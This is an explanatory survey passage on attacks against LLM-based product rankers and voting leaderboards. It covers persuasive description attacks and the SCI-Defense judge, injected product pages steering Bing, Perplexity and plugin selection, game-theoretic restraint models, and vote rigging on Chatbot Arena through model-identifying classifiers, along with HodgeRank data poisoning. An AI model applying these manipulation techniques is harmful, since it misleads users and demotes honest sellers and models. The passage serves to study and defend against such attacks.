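A platform can try to block attacks before they affect the ranking, but its defence may also push honest products down. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a description tries to persuade the ranker. The model looks for appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any flagged product to the bottom of the list and records the reason so the seller can appeal.

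A language model wrote the 1,152 attacks used to test the system, revising each text up to five times to get the target into first place. Half the attacks imitated a chain of reasoning and half imitated a customer review. The system detected 89.6 per cent of the reasoning attacks and 96.2 per cent of the review attacks, and it wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a target into the top three.

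On a smaller sample, Yu and colleagues compared the system with two defences that change every description. One paraphrases it and the other cuts it to 500 characters.

| | Paraphrasing | Cutting | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings changed or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest items pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

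The system harms far fewer honest sellers, but it harms some of them badly, because a flagged product drops to the bottom of the ranking however well it ranked before. A false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would wrongly flag 12,000 products in a catalogue of a million honest listings.

The detection rates depend on the type of attack. A simple length check caught 87 per cent of the reasoning attacks and 80 per cent of the reviews, with about the same share of false alarms, because the attack texts were typically more than three times as long as honest ones. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, the length check failed, and their own defence barely reduced the number of successful attacks. However, the shorter attacks were weaker, putting the target in the top three in 17.5 to 19 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the full versions.

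The judge often misses attacks that don't argue for the product. The defence detected only 0.8 per cent of texts that list every imaginable use for the product, although these texts improved the product's rank in 17.5 per cent of queries. Of 51 successful rewrites that added material such as quotations, citations, statistics or keywords, the defence blocked 10, while paraphrasing blocked 35.

The main tests also used a single model, GPT-4o-mini, as attacker, ranker and judge, and a model may recognize its own style of persuasion more easily. A larger model from the same family agreed with 98.9 per cent of the judge's decisions, which is reassuring but not conclusive. TopCited.ai, one of the affiliations on the paper, already runs the system, so independent tests would be useful.

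The GEO-BENCH study used a different judge, set to flag 6 per cent of unedited descriptions. The judge flagged nearly all of the StealthRank texts but only 22 per cent of TAP's when a stronger language model wrote them. Filtering reduced TAP's average gain from 0.177 to 0.136. In that benchmark, persuasive text raised products further than optimized tokens did and was harder to filter out.

### When several sellers attack at once

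Each seller attack in RAF, GEO-BENCH and SCI-Defense changes one product while the competing products stay the same. If an attack brings in customers, rival sellers have a reason to copy it.

Nestaas and colleagues tested this by asking Bing and Perplexity, another search assistant, to recommend one of four competing products. They varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. A seller who hadn't yet attacked could get more recommendations by joining in, however many rivals were already attacking. But when all four attacked, every seller got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, the language model they used through Perplexity, often made no recommendation when several pages contained attacks.

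This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but they would all be better off if nobody attacked.

The researchers found a similar pattern with plugins, outside tools that a language model can choose to call. They offered models several news plugins whose descriptions competed for selection. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral plugin that collected news from many sources. A single attacking rival could raise its own selection rate from zero to over 90 per cent, but when several rivals attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo could call several plugins for one request and mostly ignored the neutral one. The attacking plugins still lost selections overall once they competed with one another.

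These tests used invented product pages, and most of the requests told the search assistant to look on the researchers' website. They show what happened once the pages reached the language model, but a real seller would first have to get a page into the search results. The tests date from 2024, and Microsoft was already adding protections after the researchers reported the problem.

### Why sellers might hold back

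Sellers compete repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation might discourage them from attacking. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two identical sellers. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to attack, and they split a market worth 1. Hu also co-authored the RAF and GEO-BENCH papers.

An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller gets the whole market. If neither succeeds, they share it equally. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk to β, a number below 1, because the search results have become worse and users trust them less. A seller's expected profit in one round is then:

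- 1/2 if neither attacks
- 1/2 + p/2 − c if only this seller attacks
- (1 − p)/2 if only the rival attacks
- 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both attack

Suppose each attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time and costs 0.05, and the market shrinks to 0.4 when both sellers' attacks succeed. The table shows one seller's expected profit.

| | Rival doesn't attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't attack | 0.50 | 0.20 |
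| Seller attacks | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Against a passive rival, attacking raises the seller's profit by 0.25. If the rival responds by attacking too, the seller's profit falls to 0.34, which is 0.16 less than before anyone attacked. An experiment that edits only one product can measure the gain against a passive rival, but not whether the seller would keep any of it after the rival responds.

Hu assumes that each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. An attacker gains once, then loses in every round that follows. Holding back is worthwhile if

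δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

In the example, sellers refrain from attacking only if δ, the weight they give to future profits, is at least 0.61. A higher cost makes attacks less attractive. A smaller β does too, because a long conflict then destroys more of the market.

A partly successful defence can encourage attacks that wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose δ is 0.60 and the other values stay the same. At an attack success rate of 90 per cent, a conflict would do so much damage that δ only has to reach 0.58 for the sellers to hold back, so they do. If a defence reduces the success rate to 60 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.61 and attacking becomes worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.56 and the sellers hold back again.

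Cheap attacks can be tempting even if they rarely succeed. If an attack costs 0.01 and succeeds 24 per cent of the time, about the share of targets that TAP moved to first place, the threshold rises to 0.80. The comparison is rough because reaching first place doesn't win a seller the whole market.

The model's assumptions make restraint look easier than it probably is. In the model, each seller can see whether the other attacked in the previous round, but real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and may not know whether a rival attacked or improved its product. Hu acknowledges that this uncertainty would make cooperation harder. Even in the model, restraint is only one stable outcome. If both sellers expect the other to attack in every round, each does better by attacking too (0.34 rather than 0.20).

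### Competing against authors who respond

*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to compete against rivals that also revise their text. Several models start with the same document and compete to rank first for a query. After each round, they receive the ranking but not the scores or the ranking function, and all revise their documents at the same time.

To train a competitor, Mordo and colleagues had a language model write many versions of a document, ranked them, and taught the model to prefer the highest-ranked version over the lowest. In one variant, the versions came from a simulated contest between copies of the model, so the training data also reflected how rivals responded over several rounds. The researchers report that the trained models consistently beat models that only received instructions, including under ranking functions they hadn't trained on.

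This result is better evidence of a lasting gain than a test against unchanging products, because the opponents could respond in every round. But the opponents lacked the same training, so it may show only that a better writer beats weaker ones. The rankers also scored each document separately, so an author couldn't directly lower a rival's score.

If every author used the trained model, they couldn't all keep the advantage. The average rank of five competing documents is always 3, however well their authors write, so in an arms race over rank alone, the authors as a group lose only the effort they put in. In the experiments on Bing and Perplexity, the sellers could lose more, because the language model sometimes recommended none of them.

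## When changing a rival's results is the easier attack

A sports league or a language-model leaderboard ranks candidates by scores fitted to the results of many two-way comparisons. An attacker has no search photograph or product description to edit, and instead adds or alters results. Because all the scores are fitted together, the attacker can promote one candidate through comparisons between others.

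### From comparisons to scores

Many language-model leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate i a score s_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two candidates with equal scores have an even chance of winning against each other. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning. The leaderboard picks the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Under those scores, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, ranking candidates by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

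HodgeRank fits the scores by least squares instead. Let r_ij be the share of votes for i over j minus the share for j over i, and let n_ij be the number of votes on that pair. HodgeRank minimizes the sum over all pairs of

n_ij (r_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

Suppose A, B and C are three new candidates, and each pair has 100 votes.

| Pair | Votes | Result | Fitted difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
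| B against A | 60 to 40 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| B against C | 70 to 30 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| A against C | 70 to 30 | 0.4 | 0.333 |

No scores can match all three results. If B is 0.2 better than A, and A is 0.4 better than C, B should beat C by 0.6, but it wins by only 0.4. HodgeRank spreads the discrepancy evenly, so each fitted difference differs from its result by 0.067. With equal numbers of votes, a candidate's score is the sum of its results divided by the number of candidates. B scores (0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2, A scores 0.067 and C scores −0.267.

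If an attacker changes only the votes between B and C, from 70–30 to 45–55, C beats B by 0.1. A still scores 0.067, but B drops to 0.033 and C rises to −0.1. A is now first, although none of its own comparisons changed. The Bradley–Terry order changes in the same way, because B's total falls from 130 wins to 105 while A keeps its 110.

Promoting A takes the fewest flips when the attacker changes votes between A and B. Each flip takes a win from B and gives it to A, so 11 are enough. Flipping votes between B and C takes 21, the same as flipping votes between A and C. B's comparisons with C still matter because they give the attacker more votes to flip, and because an attacker who can't change A's results can still use them.

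Missing comparisons make this indirect attack more effective. If A and B had never been compared directly, each flipped vote between B and C would move the gap between A and B by 0.02, three times as much as before.

### Raising one model or lowering its neighbour

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a Bradley–Terry ranking. Developers have a motive to cheat because a high rank is good publicity.

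The hidden names are meant to prevent this. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers that recognized most of the models they tested with over 95 per cent accuracy on the best prompts. They then used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when a chosen model appears, either always for it or always against it.

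The table uses their results to compare how many votes it took to swap two neighbouring models at the top of the ranking by promoting the lower one or demoting the higher one.

| Places swapped | Voting for the lower model | Voting against the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 696 | 557 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 903 | 454 |
| 3rd and 4th | 1,236 | 3,125 |
| 4th and 5th | 322 | 163 |

Attacking the rival took fewer votes in three of the four swaps. The exception involved the third-place model, a version of GPT-4o with 77,509 recorded votes, about four times as many as the model below it. In all four swaps, the easier model to attack was the one with fewer recorded votes, whose score moves more with each new vote.

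The attacker also has to wait for the chosen model to appear. Raising the fifth-placed model to fourth took only 322 votes, but about 18,000 prompts.

### Voting in every battle

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this waste by using the battles in which the target doesn't appear. The attacker guesses which two models wrote the answers. For each possible vote, including a tie or an abstention, the attacker refits the Bradley–Terry scores and checks the gap between the target and the model one place above it. The attacker then casts the vote that helps the target most.

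Refitting requires the site's past voting records. A second version requires only the published scores. It uses the chess rating formula to estimate how each vote would change the scores of the two models in the battle.

Min and colleagues tested both versions on the records of 129 models. The table shows the average number of places gained by targets that started around 92nd. The battle count includes battles in which the attacker abstained.

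| New battles | Voting only in the target's battles | Voting in all battles, using past votes | Voting in all battles, using published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

The number of useful battles helps explain the difference. If the site picks pairs at random, any one of 129 models appears in 1.6 per cent of battles. To climb ten places, the target has to pass ten rivals, and at least one of those ten appears in 15 per cent of battles. Even when the target never appeared, the attacks on all battles raised it by five or six places.

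Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but on average a gain of five places took about 1,000 battles per place, and the larger gains in the table took at least 2,000 per place. Leading models were also harder to move up. In a test on 22 further models, many of them near the top, the average gain was only about two places, compared with about one when the attacker voted only in the target's battles. One model stayed in fourth place under every attack.

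### What the simulations leave out

In the tests by Min and colleagues described so far, the attacker always knew which models were competing. They also ran a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, in which the attacker identified the models with a classifier that was right about 80 per cent of the time on new prompts. Four targets rose by about five places on average when the attacker had the past votes, and by about three when it had only the published scores. An attacker who always recognized the target but voted only in its battles raised it by about two places.

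The researchers also collected real answers from three models through the site, and their classifier identified which model wrote 328 of the 360 answers. Honest votes cast at the same time barely weakened the attack. Even with 100,000 honest votes added, the version that uses past votes gained ten places.

None of these votes reached the real leaderboard, so the simulations don't show whether the site would have accepted them. An attacker would also have to send thousands of prompts without triggering the site's limits and keep the classifier up to date as new models joined.

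### Defences and the platform's response

Min and colleagues tested three defences. The first suspends users who repeat the same vote many times in a row. It removed about 80 per cent of the gain made by an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent, but an attacker who votes in every battle doesn't produce that pattern.

The second looks for users whose votes differ statistically from everyone else's. It caught the attack that uses past votes, but when the attacker cast about 20 per cent of votes honestly, detection fell to 20 per cent and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its gain. The version that uses published scores was hard to detect even without these honest votes.

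The third ignores any vote for a model when the current scores give its opponent more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. This cut the gain from ten places to six for one version of the attack and from nine or ten to seven for the other. It also discards honest votes for the model expected to lose, so it could make strong models look stronger than they are and stop an underrated model from rising.

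Huang and colleagues instead tried to make attacks expensive. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each battle, at about $2.20 per battle. The 18,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to fourth place would then cost about $40,000. A developer that marks its own model's answers with a hidden watermark could avoid most of that cost.

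They also proposed adding noise to the published scores. An attacker who copies the public ranking to look like an ordinary voter would then copy its errors and stand out. More noise makes the attacker easier to catch, but it also makes the leaderboard less accurate.

Both teams warned the platform in 2024. By January 2025, it had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. The platform said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though some may have gone unnoticed.

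### Adding models and choosing prompts

Later work suggests that an attacker may not need to recognize every model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applied a voting rule to about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. This tends to lower strong models, which the target usually has to pass. With at most 10,000 added votes, the rule raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 of them into the top five.

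Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster of rivals with slightly higher scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) uses such small gaps to test how stable a leaderboard is. It starts with the closest scores on either side of the top-k boundary, looks for a few influential votes, and refits the scores without them to confirm that the ranking changes. The check takes under three minutes for about 50,000 votes on a personal computer, so a leaderboard's operator could use it to find places that depend on only a few votes.

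An attacker can also add competitors. Suppose B beats A by 55 votes to 45, A beats C by 65 to 35, and B beats C by 60 to 40. B has 115 wins in total and A has 110. If the attacker enters two copies of C that get the same results as C, B will have 235 wins and A will have 240, so A takes first place although no voter has changed their mind. With a pointwise ranker, adding copies of C could never reverse the order of A and B.

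Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate earns one point for every candidate a voter ranks below it. Bradley–Terry scores in effect follow the same rule. In their tests, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one target from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places.

Voters can also skew a ranking by asking questions that suit one model, even if they judge every answer honestly. Adding battles in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Combining chosen prompts with added copies raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

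To limit the effect of copies, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. For skewed prompts, they suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. They knew of no leaderboard that protected against either attack.

A larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate because the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already recorded. The main text leaderboard has over five million votes, so a rise that takes 2,000 votes in the smaller collection might take about 100,000 there. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test their attacks on the live site.

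### A desired ranking as a fixed point

A voter can only add results, but someone with access to the stored data can also delete or flip them. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, study an attacker who can do all three without limit and wants a chosen candidate to come first. They write this goal as constraints on the fitted scores, as in a targeted attack on a classifier.

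The attack then imposes a stricter requirement by fixing every candidate's score. It reassigns the original score values, giving the target the highest one and keeping the other candidates in their original order. Next, it looks for vote counts that would make HodgeRank produce exactly these scores. With the scores fixed, HodgeRank's best-fit condition is linear in the vote counts, so the attacker can use quadratic programming to find the counts closest to the originals that satisfy it.

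In the three-candidate example, the attacker would aim for scores of 0.2 for A, 0.067 for B and −0.267 for C. If each pair keeps its 100 votes, the smallest change that produces these scores flips about 13 votes from B to A, seven from C to A, and seven from B to C. Flipping 11 votes from B to A would have been enough to put A first, so the other 16 of the 27 flips are needed only to match the exact scores.

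The extra changes do hide the attack better. When C's votes against B rose from 30 to 55, the results formed a loop in which B beat A, A beat C and C beat B. Each fitted difference then missed its result by 0.233 instead of 0.067, which a careful operator might notice. After the 27 flips, each difference still misses by 0.067, so the altered data look as consistent as the original data.

Ma and colleagues describe the attack as a game between the attacker, who turns the desired scores into votes, and HodgeRank, which turns the votes back into scores. The desired scores are a fixed point if they come back unchanged. The researchers prove that this happens when the attacker knows and can change all the data, provided that some set of votes satisfies the conditions. They call the fixed point a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

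Unlike a competing seller, though, HodgeRank applies the same formula whatever the attacker does, so it doesn't adjust to the attack or discount suspicious votes. The fixed point therefore means that HodgeRank, working correctly on the altered votes, produces the scores the attacker wanted, but it doesn't limit how many votes the attacker has to change.

The results on real data were mixed. In votes from an Irish election with 14 candidates, the attack on HodgeRank produced the complete desired order for all four targets. Ma and colleagues also used 8,017 comparisons of 30 photographs, in which volunteers judged which of two people looked older. All five targets reached first place, but Kendall's tau between the resulting and desired orders was only 0.16 to 0.34.

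That is a poor result, because the desired order was the original one with one photograph moved to the top. Such a move changes at most 29 of the 435 pairs, so the original ranking already had a tau of at least 0.87 against the desired one. The attack put its target first but scrambled much of the rest. Rounding the altered counts to whole votes may have contributed. About 20 per cent of the volunteers' answers also contradicted the true ages, which may have made the scores harder to control.

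The result also depended on what the attacker knew. When the attacker knew the original order of the photographs but not their scores, one of the five targets finished fifth instead of first.

### Altering data and editing an input

An attacker who can change every comparison can produce any order by making the candidate meant to rank higher win each one. With ten candidates, the attacker controls 45 results, while there are only nine independent differences between the scores. An attacker who edits a search photograph moves only one point, so some orders are impossible to produce.

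An attacker who casts false votes on a leaderboard is limited by access and numbers. Attackers can't cast part of a vote, most can only add votes, and each vote counts for less as the total grows. A successful attack also reaches more people than an edited photograph does, because false votes change the leaderboard for everyone until someone removes them, while the photograph affects only the searches that use it.

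As in the earlier comparison with classifiers, producing a full order still can't take fewer changes than putting that order's top item first. The results on photographs are consistent with this, since with full information the attack reached first place every time but never produced the full order. But competition doesn't always make an attack harder, because here the attacker can promote the target by changing its rivals' results.

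These studies can't settle whether rankings are easier to attack than classifiers, because none of them ran a fair comparison. Ma and colleagues distinguish attacks on a trained model's inputs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. False votes are closer to poisoning, so a fair test would compare them with false training examples for a classifier, using the same share of altered data.
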